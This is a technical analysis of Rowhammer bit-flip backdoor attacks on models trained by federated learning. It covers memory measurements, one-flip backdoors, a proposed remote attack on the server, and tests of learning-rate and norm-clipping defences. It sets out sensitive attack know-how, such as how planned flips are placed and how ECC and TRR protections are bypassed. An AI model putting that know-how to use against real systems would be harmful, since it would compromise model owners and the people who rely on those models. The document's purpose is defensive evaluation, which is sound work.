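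An attacker could also leave the training alone and use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unmodified model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* argues that backdoors triggered by a pixel pattern are strictly weaker than adversarial examples. Both require the attacker to change the input, but the backdoor also requires an attack during training. This applies especially to CoBF, whose trigger is a patch and whose goal is any wrong answer. An attacker with a copy of the finished model could probably design a patch that caused many errors without flipping any bits.

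CoBF is useful mainly to an attacker who will never see the finished model. That situation is plausible when hospitals or banks share a private model, but much less plausible when a company ships the model inside an app. Such an attacker could still try a patch designed on the public pretrained model, but the failed attempt with diluted flips suggests that the patch may not transfer well to the finished model.

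## Measurements of memory: which bits can be flipped, and on which machines

In the simulation by Vuillod and colleagues, a planned flip fails only if training has already changed the bit. On a real machine, the attacker also needs a suitable memory cell for every flip.

The best measurements come from attacks on models that have finished training. An attacker on a federated client would face the same hardware limits and several more, because training keeps changing the weights and the server's averaging dilutes the flips.

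### Why attackers plan one flip per page

In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) hammered a 128-megabyte block of DDR3 memory and recorded which bits flipped. They found 381,962 flippable cells, which is only 0.036% of the block but averages about 12 per page. They also cite an earlier method that caused flips in 99.9% of the rows of DDR4 chips. An attacker can therefore flip some bit in almost any part of memory, but flipping one particular bit is much harder.

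The attacker cannot move a weight within its page, but may be able to get the whole page placed somewhere else in memory. A planned flip is possible if some page-sized block has a flippable cell at the right position and in the right direction. Suppose a page has S bits and an average of n flippable cells, and the attacker has mapped N pages. If the cells are evenly spread, the chance of finding a page that allows k chosen flips at once is about

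1 − (1 − (n/S)^k)^N

With S and N both 32,768 and n = 34, Tol and colleagues calculate that the chance of finding a place for a page is almost 1 if the page needs one flip, 0.03 if it needs two and 0.00003 if it needs three. In their tests, they likewise always found a place for a page that needed one flip, and never for a page that needed several in a given direction. They therefore plan at most one flip per page, and Vuillod and colleagues adopt their rule.

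The estimates for two and three flips are probably too high. An average of 34 cells per page would mean 1.1 million in the whole block, nearly three times as many as the researchers found. That average also includes cells that flip in either direction, although each planned flip needs a specific direction. The block actually averages 5.8 cells per page in each direction. At that rate, the chance is 99.7% for one flip and about 0.1% for two, which strengthens the case for the rule.

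The rule is a practical limit, though, and depends on how much memory the attacker has mapped. In 16 gigabytes of the same memory, a given pair of flips would have about a 12% chance of fitting somewhere. Mapping the 128-megabyte block took 94 minutes, so mapping 16 gigabytes at that rate would take more than eight days.

### The match rate between planned and available flips

Tol and colleagues then measured how many planned flips a real chip could deliver. Their match rate is

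(flips available / flips planned) × (1 − δ/S) × 100%

where δ is the number of accidental flips in a page. They applied it to a small image classifier, ResNet-20, with 8-bit weights. BadNet retrains the whole model on triggered images, and TBT is one of the older attacks that Cai and colleagues adapted to fine-tuning.

| Method | Flips planned | Flips available | Match rate | Success with all planned flips | Success with available flips |
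|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 172,891 | 33 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 2.6% |
| TBT | 44 | 1 | 2.27% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Tol and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 99.99% | 94.6% | 92.7% |

TBT fails because it changes only the last layer, which fits on a single page, so 43 of its 44 flips break the one-flip-per-page rule. Tol and colleagues' own method spreads its flips over the whole network and chooses the trigger to suit them. It needed 99 flips for ResNet-18 and 1,475 for the larger ResNet-50.

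The match rate reliably shows whether the wanted flips are available, but it hardly reflects accidental damage. A hundred accidental flips in a page would lower it by only 0.3%, even though a single one could ruin a model with 32-bit weights. Tol and colleagues' models tolerated accidental flips because their weights were 8-bit integers, which have a narrow range. The team also hammered less intensely, which reduced accidental flips to about four per target page.

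The CoBF simulation doesn't check whether a suitable memory cell exists for each flip. That makes sense for memory like the kind Tol and colleagues used, where a suitable cell almost always exists, but other machines have far fewer flippable cells.

### One-flip backdoors and the scarcity of cells

In 2025, two attacks on finished models reduced the number of flips needed to one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presented OneFlip, which works on full-precision models. Over four image datasets, it succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduced SOLEFLIP, which does the same to quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits. Its success rate averaged 98.9%, with no average loss of accuracy. *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices,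 Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* (Johnivan, August 2025) reported that OneFlip had not yet appeared outside research.

Neither attack would work unchanged in a federation, because averaging would dilute the single flip. But the SOLEFLIP researchers also counted the flippable cells on their machines, which makes it possible to estimate how often an attacker would find the right one.

The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports 22,918 flippable cells on two machines, split almost equally between the two flip directions. The chance that a machine has at least one cell for a given flip can be estimated from this count. A page has 32,768 bit positions, each of which could flip in either direction, so there are 65,536 possible flips. The machines average 11,459 flippable cells each, or 0.17 per possible flip. If the cells are evenly spread, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.17),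 or about 16%.

The supplement doesn't state how much memory the researchers mapped, so the 16% applies to that memory and not necessarily to the whole machine. If they had mapped ten times as much similar memory, the figure would be 83%.

*ROBBIN* is useful for comparison because it covers three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. It mapped about 262,000 pages (1 gigabyte) of each module and counted the pages with at least one flippable cell. Since a page may contain several such cells, the counts give a minimum number of cells, and therefore a minimum chance. The last column of this table applies to the weight of 0.064 from the earlier example, whose chain of five flips uses three different bits.

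| Memory mapped | Flippable cells | Chance of a cell for one given flip | Chance of cells for all three bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, 128 MB (Tol and colleagues) | 381,962 | 99.7% | 99% |
| SOLEFLIP, average machine | 11,459 | 16% | 0.4% |
| SK Hynix DDR4, 1 GB (*ROBBIN*) | At least 18,637 | At least 25% | At least 1.5% |
| Micron DDR4, 1 GB (*ROBBIN*) | At least 96,293 | At least 77% | At least 46% |
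| Samsung DDR4, 1 GB (*ROBBIN*) | At least 159,719 | At least 91% | At least 76% |

Nearly all of CoBF's 36 chains for ResNet-18 could run as planned on the DDR3 block, but with the average SOLEFLIP map, most would lack at least one of the bits they need. Whether the attack is feasible therefore depends on the victim's memory module and how much of it the attacker has mapped, which the attacker can learn only after getting a program onto the machine.

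The scarcity of flippable bits matters much less to an attacker who needs only one flip and can choose among several weights. With 20 suitable weights and a 16% chance that each can be flipped, there is a 97% chance that at least one can be. CoBF works only if most of its flips succeed. Its attacker could search for a different list of weights that suits the victim's memory, but could not then reuse the same list against every victim.

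### The same attack on different memory modules

*ROBBIN* also tested OneFlip and the method of Tol and colleagues on all three DDR4 modules. OneFlip reduced the clean accuracy of a VGG-16 with 32-bit weights from 93.3% to 75.2% on the SK Hynix module, 52.5% on the Micron one and 66.7% on the Samsung one, losses that an owner would probably notice. Its backdoor succeeded between 70.1% and 85.6% of the time.

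Unintended flips caused this damage. Hammering a page flips every vulnerable cell in it whose stored value matches the cell's flip direction. When the researchers ran Tol and colleagues' method on an 8-bit VGG-16, hammering 95 pages of the SK Hynix module produced 539 flips, and hammering 112 pages of the Micron module produced 3,409. The averages were about 6 and 30 flips per page, respectively, although the plan called for one.

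Those numbers are a serious problem for CoBF, which attacks 32-bit weights. In the mildest of these tests, a hammered page had about 1.2 unintended flips, so ten pages, the maximum in one CoBF participation, would have about 12. If each flip is equally likely to hit any of a weight's 32 bits, the chance that at least one of the 12 hits the top exponent bit is about 32%.

This would happen to an attacker who used the first suitable page for each flip. An attacker with a good map of the vulnerable cells could avoid pages that have one in such a position, but would then have fewer pages to choose from, and might have very few on a module with 30 flips per page.

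### Building the backdoor from the flips a machine offers

*ROBBIN* accounts for unintended flips by scoring each page of the model by how much its possible flips would help the backdoor. For the most promising pages, it tries up to 20 places in memory, applies all the flips that each place would cause, and keeps the place that raises the success rate most without lowering clean accuracy too far.

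This gave a success rate of about 90% on all three modules, using 18 to 130 hammered pages, but it reduced accuracy more than attacks that assume perfect control. For 32-bit models, clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to about 85% on ResNet-20 and from 93.3% to a little over 85% on VGG-16. Much of the attack's success also came from the trigger itself, which fooled an unmodified ResNet-20 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% of the time with 8-bit weights.

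*BridgeHammer* applies the same planning method to a model running on integrated graphics, a graphics processor built into the same chip as the CPU. Unlike a separate graphics card, this processor can use the computer's main memory, so a program on the CPU can flip bits in the model's weights just before the graphics processor reads them.

The researchers tested three models at two precisions on an Intel desktop. Every page ended up where they wanted it, and every mapped flip reappeared. The backdoors needed between 18 and 342 pages, with 70 to 1,701 flips in total, and succeeded 88.9% of the time on average. Average clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 86.3%. The largest loss was 11 points, for ResNet-50 with 32-bit weights.

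The attacker in *BridgeHammer* has abilities that CoBF's attacker may lack, such as pausing the victim's program twice, once to move the pages and once to hammer them. On Linux, an ordinary program can normally pause only programs that belong to the same user, and an attacker with that access to a federated client would hardly need Rowhammer.

Both experiments suggest that an attacker who knows the memory well can make precise, repeatable changes to a model. But in both, the attacker also knows every weight of the finished model and can test the combined effect of all the flips beforehand, which CoBF's attacker cannot do.

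### Protections in ordinary and server memory

Target Row Refresh (TRR), the protection built into DDR4 chips, can track only a limited number of frequently activated rows. Attackers defeated it by activating many other rows as decoys, so that the chip failed to protect the neighbours of the real attack rows. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest attack of this kind caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

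DDR5 is harder to attack than DDR4. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered DDR5's version of TRR and found considerably fewer blind spots than in DDR4's, but they still got around it. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the result as the first use of Rowhammer to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5 memory. The evidence covers a small part of the market, since the tests used one AMD platform and 15 modules, all made by SK Hynix (Tom's Hardware, *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*).

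The researchers told The Hacker News (*RowHammer Attack*, 2025) that memory already in use cannot be updated and will stay vulnerable for many years. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the bit flips on their test systems.

Servers usually also have error-correcting code (ECC). A common type corrects one wrong bit in a small block of data and detects two. Three or more wrong bits can escape detection, or lead the memory to "correct" the data to another wrong value. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) exploited such errors to corrupt the public keys in a server's memory. The server then accepted messages that the original key had not signed. They describe this as the first complete Rowhammer attack on Intel servers with DDR4 ECC memory from Hynix.

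ECC is therefore not a complete defence, but it is a much bigger obstacle to CoBF than to an attack on a key. CoBF flips single bits on separate pages, and ECC corrects single-bit errors. To get a change past ECC, the attacker would need at least three flips in the same few bytes, which hold only a handful of 32-bit weights. Tol and colleagues estimated that the chance of finding a place for three chosen flips even in the same page was 0.00003. An attacker who corrupts a key may be able to use many different wrong values, but CoBF needs specific small changes to specific weights, up to ten at a time.

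### Memory on graphics cards

In 2025, GPUHammer used Rowhammer bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics card, to lower a model's accuracy. Until then, a client that trained on a separate graphics card had seemed safe from Rowhammer. GPUHammer produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, but Lin and colleagues list three later attacks on the same card that produced between 18 and 758 per gigabyte.

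GPUThor, presented in November 2026, is a far stronger attack than GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues tested four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC switched off and found between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte. By the calculation used for main memory, a gigabyte of the A6000's memory would have a 0.02% chance of containing a suitable cell for a given flip at GPUHammer's density, and an 83% chance at GPUThor's. On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, the chance would be 99.7%. These figures assume that an attacker can place data in 4-kilobyte pages, as in main memory. Graphics cards often manage memory in larger blocks, which would give the attacker fewer places to choose from.

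Nvidia recommends ECC as the main defence. Lin and colleagues showed that an attacker could still gain higher privileges on an A6000 with ECC switched on. They reported their findings to Nvidia in April 2026, and the company planned to publish a security notice on 25 August.

ECC on a graphics card would still help a great deal against a backdoor. In the tests without ECC, the four cards had roughly 190,000 flips in the areas examined, but these included only 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte block and two cases of three. With ECC on, a double flip stops every program on the card and forces a reset instead of quietly changing a weight. This happened about once an hour on the A6000, so the owner of a client would probably see the training crash long before a chain of flips was complete.

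A client that rents its card may not have this protection. Three of the four cards that Lin and colleagues tested were in the cloud, and the provider did not let customers turn ECC on.

Backdooring a model while it trains on a graphics card looks more plausible now than when Cai and colleagues restricted their physical attacks to CPUs, but nobody appears to have done it. The GPU attacks that Lin and colleagues describe lowered a model's accuracy, crashed the card or took control of the computer. They all used workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, so they provide little evidence about the largest data-centre accelerators, which use a different type of memory, HBM.

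### Which clients are exposed

Phones are vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. Drammer, a 2016 attack cited in *Loaded Dice* (2026), used Rowhammer on mobile devices, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) lists mobile devices among the machines on which attackers have used it to leak information or raise their privileges. There seems to be no recent public measurement of how many cells flip in current phones. An attacker could fairly easily get a program onto a phone by disguising it as a useful app. But even if every bit could flip, a phone would take part in too few training rounds for CoBF to work.

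Industrial devices may be better targets. A computer that monitors a machine can stay in service for many years with the same memory and take part in a federation throughout. Some of these devices also have integrated graphics that share main memory. *BridgeHammer* leaves tests of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are common in robots, to future work. Co-location is difficult because such a device normally runs only its owner's software.

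A hospital or bank that trains on its own server is harder to reach and probably has ECC memory. But attackers can also cause flips without running a local program. In *Thunderhammer*, Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues (2025) used malicious devices connected to a computer's expansion slot or Thunderbolt port, and they note that others have caused flips through a web browser and over a network. Causing some flips in these ways is much easier than flipping a specific bit of a specific weight at the right moment. An institution that trains on an ordinary desktop computer without ECC is more exposed, since DeepVenom, *ROBBIN* and *BridgeHammer* all succeeded on such machines.

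Attackers can most easily share a machine with a victim in the cloud, but cloud machines also tend to have the strongest protection for main memory, and customers who train models there usually rent graphics cards. The most exposed cloud client would be one that trains on a shared workstation card without ECC, or on a CPU in a machine with unprotected memory. If the provider moved the victim's job to another machine, the attacker would have to start again, since a map of one machine's memory is useless on another.

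### What a federated attack adds

An attacker who targets a finished model needs access to the right machine once, for long enough to map the memory and make the flips. In CoBF, the attacker needs access every time the victim participates in a round covered by the plan. In the federation of 100 clients, the attack lasted about 440 rounds. If a group of hospitals ran one round a day, it would take more than a year, during which the victim could replace the computer, add memory or move to another provider.

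Each time a client participates, its training program also loads the newly downloaded weights into whatever memory is available, so the attacker has to get up to ten pages into suitable places again. The attacks by Tol and colleagues and in *BridgeHammer* were easier because the victim's program used a model file that the attacker's program could also open. A federated client's working weights are private and change in every round. DeepVenom showed that an attacker can place the weights of a model in training, but only within one uninterrupted run.

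*SOLEFLIP* found that the same cells still flipped after the machines restarted, so an attacker can reuse a map of vulnerable cells. The attacker can also use the same cell in several rounds, so 165 flips do not require 165 different cells. Once a suitable cell is available, flipping it can be very reliable. *BridgeHammer* reports a 100% reproduction rate.

The attacker still has to get timing and placement right repeatedly. An attacker who did everything correctly in 90% of participations would have only a 14% chance of succeeding in 19 in a row. A failure does not necessarily end the attack, but CoBF has no step for repeating missed flips.

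Vuillod and colleagues see the gaps between participations as an advantage for the attacker, and the gaps do help with some of the preparation. Mapping one gigabyte at Tol and colleagues' speed would take about twelve and a half hours. An attacker could use the gaps to extend the map, look for cells that match the next flips and keep suitable pages ready.

But the weights for the next participation are not on the machine during a gap, because the server is still averaging them or other clients are still training them. The attacker can prepare the memory during the gap but can place the weights only after the client downloads them. From then on, the attacker has no more time than in an attack on a single machine.

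The gaps are also shortest in the federations where CoBF is most practical. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, the only pause comes while the server waits for the slowest member and calculates the average.

Vuillod and colleagues' figure of ten flips per participation is better supported. It is small compared with the 18 to 342 pages that *BridgeHammer* placed and hammered in one attack. A test on real hardware would not need a large federation. Researchers could simulate the server and all but one of the clients, train the remaining client on a computer with vulnerable memory, and hammer that memory in every round for which the server selects that client.

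## Estimate: flipping bits on the server through its clients

A bit flipped in the server's memory would avoid dilution, because every client downloads the server's copy of the model. But few attackers can run a program on the server. *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, posted May 2025, revised October 2026) proposes an attack that doesn't require this access. The attacker disturbs what the clients' microphones or cameras record, and the resulting updates make the server hammer its own memory.

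Nobody has shown that an attacker can flip bits on the server through its clients in a running federation. The estimate combines activation thresholds measured on one memory module with a simulation of the clients, using a formula that is the weakest part of the argument.

### From a microphone to the server's memory

The attack relies on sparse updates, in which each client saves bandwidth by sending only its largest weight changes (0.1% or 0.05% of the weights in these experiments). If every update changes the same weights, the server keeps accessing the same small part of its memory. The attacker plays noise near a voice assistant or puts a printed pattern in a camera's view, so that training on the disturbed recordings keeps changing the same weights. The clients are genuine, so their updates pass the server's authentication.

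The server's accesses also have to reach the memory chips. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast caches, and reading from a cache doesn't activate any row in main memory. Yuan and colleagues assume that the server receives updates through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. They also assume that the server keeps the model at a fixed place in memory, which is a common way to speed up transfers.

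A reinforcement learning agent learned by trial and error to find suitable noise, using a reward that favoured updates in the same region of the model and penalised conspicuous noise. It trained for 800 runs of 100 rounds each, during which it had access to the clients' inputs and to which weights they updated.

The simulated federations had 20 to 50 clients and trained one of three speech recognition models or MobileNetV3, a small image classifier. The researchers added the noise in software, along with effects that imitate a noisy room or a printed photograph. In the speech experiments they added it to every client's recordings, so a real attacker might need a loudspeaker near every device. They describe the noise as practically imperceptible, with a maximum amplitude of 0.1. If the recordings use the usual scale from −1 to 1, that is a tenth of the largest amplitude a recording can have,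 and people might well hear it.

### Measured thresholds and simulated overlap

Yuan and colleagues measured how many activations it takes to flip bits in one 16-gigabyte DDR4 module from Micron. They used a test board that sends commands directly to the memory, with no processor or cache in between. Single-sided hammering, which activates a row on one side of the victim row, took 185,000 to 265,000 activations depending on the data in the rows, with an average of about 240,000. Hammering from both sides took 115,000 to 165,000.

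These thresholds are high because each is the number of activations needed to flip bits in at least 95% of the module's rows. The weakest rows probably flip after far fewer. Other modules can also be far more vulnerable. Mutlu puts the threshold for recent chips with no active protection at around 10,000 activations. So the attack could be feasible with far fewer than 240,000.

The simulation measured how much successive updates overlap. For MobileNetV3, an update with 0.1% of the weights contains 2,900 weights, and with an overlap of 63.3%, about 1,840 of them also appear in the next update. Across the four models and two update sizes, the overlap ranged from 53.7% to 76.0%. The results table has no figure for undisturbed clients, but some overlap is likely without an attack, since the weights that change most in one round may well change a lot in the next.

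### The calculation

Yuan and colleagues estimate the number of activations as

expected activations = overlap × (B × T)/S

B is the memory's bandwidth, T is the 64 milliseconds between refreshes and S is the size of one update. The fraction is the largest number of updates the memory could receive before the next refresh. The tested module can transfer about 1.2 gigabytes in that time, enough for 444,000 MobileNetV3 updates of 2,900 one-byte weights. Multiplying by the 63.3% overlap gives 281,000 expected activations.

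| Model | Most updates in 64 ms, 0.1% of weights | Overlap | Expected activations | Expected activations, 0.05% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 444,000 | 63.3% | 281,000 | 518,000 |
| Conformer-CTC-S | 296,000 | 69.5% | 206,000 | 358,000 |
| Squeezeformer-XS | 286,000 | 63.1% | 180,000 | 307,000 |
| QuartzNet 5x5 | 192,000 | 76.0% | 145,000 | 233,000 |

When each update contains 0.1% of the weights, only MobileNetV3's estimate exceeds the average threshold of 240,000, but at 0.05% the estimates for all models except QuartzNet do. Halving the update size raises the estimates because twice as many updates fit into 64 milliseconds, while the overlap falls by much less than half.

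The paper's abstract describes the attack as "effectively inducing bit flips on server DRAM". This is misleading because the only bits the researchers flipped were on the test board, which they hammered directly. In the methods section, they more accurately call the comparison "a feasibility criterion rather than a deterministic guarantee of bit flips".

### How many updates could really arrive

The estimates in the table are too high even for a server that receives updates at the memory's full speed. A sparse update has to include the positions of the weights it changes, and the paper's definition of S counts them. But the published maximums match 1.2 gigabytes divided by the size of the weights alone. If each one-byte weight comes with a four-byte position, the update is five times as large, and the estimate for MobileNetV3 drops from 281,000 to about 56,000. For an update with 0.05% of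 the weights, it drops from 518,000 to about 104,000, which is below even the lowest two-sided threshold on the tested module. The estimates for the other models are even lower. Storing the positions more compactly would make these drops smaller.

A much bigger problem is that the clients could not send updates anywhere near this fast. For 50 clients to send 444,000 updates in 64 milliseconds, each would have to send one about every 7 microseconds and train on new data in between. Each client would also need an upload speed of about 3 gigabits per second.

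If all 50 clients instead happened to send one update each within the same 64 milliseconds, the formula would give 50 × 0.633, or about 32 activations. Reaching 240,000 would take about 379,000 updates in that window, because updates that arrive after the next refresh don't add to the total. In a typical cross-device federation, the server selects at most about 5,000 devices per round, based on figures from Avent and colleagues. If all their updates arrived in one window, they would produce about 3,200 activations, too few even for a chip that flips at 10,000.

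The formula counts at most one activation of the target row per update. A server might activate the row several times while processing one update, but with 50 clients, reaching the average threshold would take 4,800 activations per update, and a MobileNetV3 update contains only 2,900 weights.

Yuan and colleagues say that the number of updates is an upper bound that ignores software processing, caches and other bottlenecks. But they then multiply this bound by the overlap and treat the result as the expected number of activations.

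### Why overlap is a poor guide to activations

The simulated overlap compares updates from successive rounds, but hammering has to happen between two refreshes of a row. Even at 10,000 rounds a day, each round would take 8.6 seconds, and the memory would refresh every row about 135 times in that period. Two rounds could therefore change exactly the same weights without their row activations falling between the same two refreshes.

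Overlap is also measured in weights, but Rowhammer depends on how often the server activates a row. *Nethammer* (Lipp, Gruss and colleagues, 2018) gives a row size of 8 kilobytes, so MobileNetV3's one-byte weights would fill about 350 rows. If an ordinary update changed 2,900 weights spread evenly over the model, it would change about eight in each row, so almost every update would touch every row even without an attacker. By the formula's reasoning, concentrating the updates on fewer weights would not make the server activate a given row more often.

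Concentration might even reduce the number of activations, because further accesses to a row don't activate it again while its contents are in the memory's buffer. Lipp and colleagues explain that some memory controllers close a row early, so the next access does activate it. The number of activations therefore depends on the controller and on what else the server accesses in between.

Whether the attack works also depends on which step of the server's work is supposed to do the hammering. An incoming update normally goes into a receiving buffer, and its place there doesn't depend on which weights it changes. RDMA can bypass the processor's caches at this step, but the attacker's control over the weights makes no difference until the server adds the changes to the model. If the processor does this addition, a few kilobytes of frequently changed weights would easily fit in its cache, so most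 of the repeated accesses would never reach main memory.

The attack would be more plausible on a server that let clients write directly to the model's memory, or that used instructions designed to bypass the cache. Yuan and colleagues point out that efficient distributed training often uses such instructions. Their published activation figures all come from the formula. A direct test would count row activations on a server of this kind, with and without the noise.

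### Rowhammer attacks over real networks

Hammering a server's memory over a network is possible in other settings. In *Throwhammer*, Tatar, Konoth and colleagues (2018) flipped bits in another computer's DDR3 memory by repeatedly requesting data through RDMA. Over a 10-gigabit network, they caused one flip after about 700 seconds. At 40 gigabits per second, they flipped 464 different bits in one pair of modules and 185 in another within half an hour. They also showed how an attacker could use these flips to take over a data-storage program on the server.

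Tatar and colleagues found that the number of flips depended on packets per second, not bandwidth. At the highest speed, their setup handled 52 million packets per second, or about 3.3 million between refreshes. The attacking computer spent all its time sending small requests for data at locations it chose. A client that has to train before each update cannot send packets nearly that fast.

An attacker who controlled a client with an RDMA connection could try Throwhammer directly, without disturbing a microphone. But RDMA is used mainly in data centres, and phones and voice assistants don't normally connect to servers this way. The clients whose surroundings are easiest to disturb are therefore unlikely to have the connection the attack needs. Factory cameras on a fast private network might be an exception.

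Lipp and colleagues caused flips without RDMA by sending a server a rapid stream of ordinary network packets. The first flips appeared after as little as 300 milliseconds, and the rate reached up to 10,000 flips per hour. This worked only on systems that bypassed the cache when handling packets or that limited how much of the cache a program could use. The results support the claim that a server can hammer its own memory while processing network traffic. But the attack relied on a fast, continuous stream of packets, which federated clients don't send during normal training.

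### Corruption instead of a backdoor

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker cannot choose which rows the attack affects, so the results would be unpredictable and possibly temporary. They add that real federations usually hide their settings from outsiders, which could make the agent much less effective. An attacker with a loudspeaker wouldn't normally see which weights a client had updated.

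An attacker who can't control which bits flip has practically no chance of planting a designed backdoor. In the client-side attack that Vuillod and colleagues simulated, the attacker flips 36 chosen bits in ResNet-18. A random flip in the model's weights would have about a one in ten million chance of hitting one of those 36, and many flips might land in data outside the model.

Random flips can still do damage. Lipp and colleagues also could not choose which bits flipped, and they describe corrupted files and services that stayed broken after the attack. A successful attack on a federated server would probably crash it or make the shared model less accurate. If the operator noticed and had an undamaged copy of the model from an earlier round, training could resume from that copy.

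## Tests of defences

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so operators may not realise they need to restore an earlier copy. A defence therefore has to keep the flips from creating a backdoor during training or find the backdoor afterwards. Vuillod and colleagues tested a higher learning rate and norm clipping against CoBF in their simulated federation, using ResNet-18 on traffic signs for both. Cai and colleagues tested other defences on single machines.

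Filtering the training data, a common defence against backdoors, cannot help against this attack. The filters detect examples that contain a trigger or have a wrong label, and the victim's data contain neither, because the attacker changes only the weights.

### Raising the learning rate

CoBF needs the chosen bits to keep the values they had in the public model, and a higher learning rate changes more of them before the attacker can flip them. Vuillod and colleagues measured the share of planned flips that were still possible when their turn came:

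| Learning rate | 1 flip per participation | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| 0.001 | 84.3% | 93.5% | 94.1% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 0.005 | 62.6% | 70.8% | 77.9% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| 0.01 | Unstable, usually failed | Unstable, usually failed | Unstable, usually failed | Unstable, usually failed | Unstable, usually failed |

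The losses add up because most weights need several flips. If failures were independent and the attacker made ten flips per participation, all five flips in a chain would succeed 89% of the time at a rate of 0.001 and 52% of the time at 0.005. With one flip per participation at 0.005, the chance would be 10%. The attacker's real odds are probably better, since some flips fail only because the weight has already drifted towards its target.

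At the two lowest learning rates, the backdoor still worked 94% of the time after 500 rounds. At higher rates, results varied much more between runs, and honest training erased the backdoor much faster. At rates of 0.007 and above, both the attack and ordinary training became unstable, which would probably alert the operator. Vuillod and colleagues blame the flips for disrupting training at 0.01, so an attack that fails to plant a backdoor can still damage the model.

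They recommend the highest learning rate that suits the system. They don't report the accuracy of an unattacked federation at learning rates of 0.005 or above, so it isn't clear how much accuracy would be lost by following this advice.

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measured how training settings affect both clean accuracy and the success of backdoor attacks by malicious clients. They trained a small image classifier with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest success rate of the A3FL attack by only 4.3 percentage points, but lowered those of three other attacks by 32 to 52 points. A rate of 0.2 gave much of this protection with about the same clean accuracy as 0.05. Tuning several training settings together shortened the lifespan of A3FL's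 backdoor by up to 98.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

These rates are far higher than those in Vuillod and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, so the numbers don't apply there, but the direction of the effect probably does. CoBF's attacker also has fewer ways to respond than a malicious client, which can raise its own learning rate, although Lachnit and Karame found that this helps only up to a point. In CoBF, the victim trains with the server's settings, and the number format determines the size of each flip. The attacker can respond only by making more flips per participation to try to finish sooner.

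### Why the same rate hurts less on one machine

WBP is the single-machine attack from which CoBF takes its list of flips. Cai and colleagues tested its pruned version on four models at a rate of 0.005, and it succeeded between 98.2% and 99.9% of the time. They did not test it at 0.01, where CoBF usually failed, so the two attacks may differ less than these results suggest.

Averaging could still explain much of the difference. WBP's pruned attack on ResNet-18 makes its 11 flips 50 training steps apart and finishes in about 550 steps. CoBF's last flip in ResNet-18 comes at round 54 on average, and each client takes dozens of steps per round, so the weights have had longer to change by the time of the later flips. Each flip in a chain also depends on a forecast of the shared weight, made on the assumption that the other clients don't change it. That forecast becomes less accurate as the learning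 rate rises.

Making several flips at once is a less likely explanation. When Cai and colleagues made all of WBP's flips in VGG-16 at once, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.7% when they spaced the flips 50 steps apart.

A higher learning rate can also weaken single-machine attacks. DeepVenom's average success rate fell from 97.8% to 85.5% when Cai and colleagues raised the victim's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 with the Adam optimiser.

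### Norm clipping

Norm clipping limits how far one client can move the shared model in a round. In the usual form, which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* describes, the server replaces each client's change Δk with

Δk / max(1, ‖Δk‖/τ)

where ‖Δk‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, and τ is the threshold. Changes with a norm below τ pass unaltered. The server scales larger ones down until their norm equals τ.

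Vuillod and colleagues print this formula with the client's weights in place of the changes to them, probably by mistake. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If their typical size were 0.01, their norm would be about 33, and a threshold of 1 would divide every weight by 33 in every round. The paper's adaptive attack compares τ with the change in a weight, which also suggests that the experiment clipped changes.

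The backdoor succeeded fully at thresholds above 1, partially at 1, and not at all below 1. Vuillod and colleagues note that experiments on backdoor attacks usually set the threshold at 1 or more, so a server with a typical setting might not be safe.

Ten flips that each raise a weight from 0.064 to 1.024 have a combined norm of about 3.0. With a threshold of 1, the server cuts each change from 0.96 to about 0.32. The next table shows one of these weights going through its planned chain with five clients per round, assuming that the other nine follow the same path and that honest training changes nothing.

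| Participation | Place value of planned bit | Shared weight without clipping | Shared weight with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (×16) | 0.256 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 2 (×4) | 0.410 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 2 (×4) | 0.655 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 1 (×2) | 0.786 | 0.254 |
| 5 | 1 (×2) | 0.944 | 0.254 |

Clipping slows this chain and also stops it early. At 0.254, the bit with place value 1 is already 1, so the last two flips have no effect and the weight reaches only a quarter of its target.

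The threshold has to be lower than for many older attacks. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a threshold of 10 reduced a backdoor's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without affecting the main task. CoBF's ten flips have a norm of 3.0, so that threshold would leave them unchanged.

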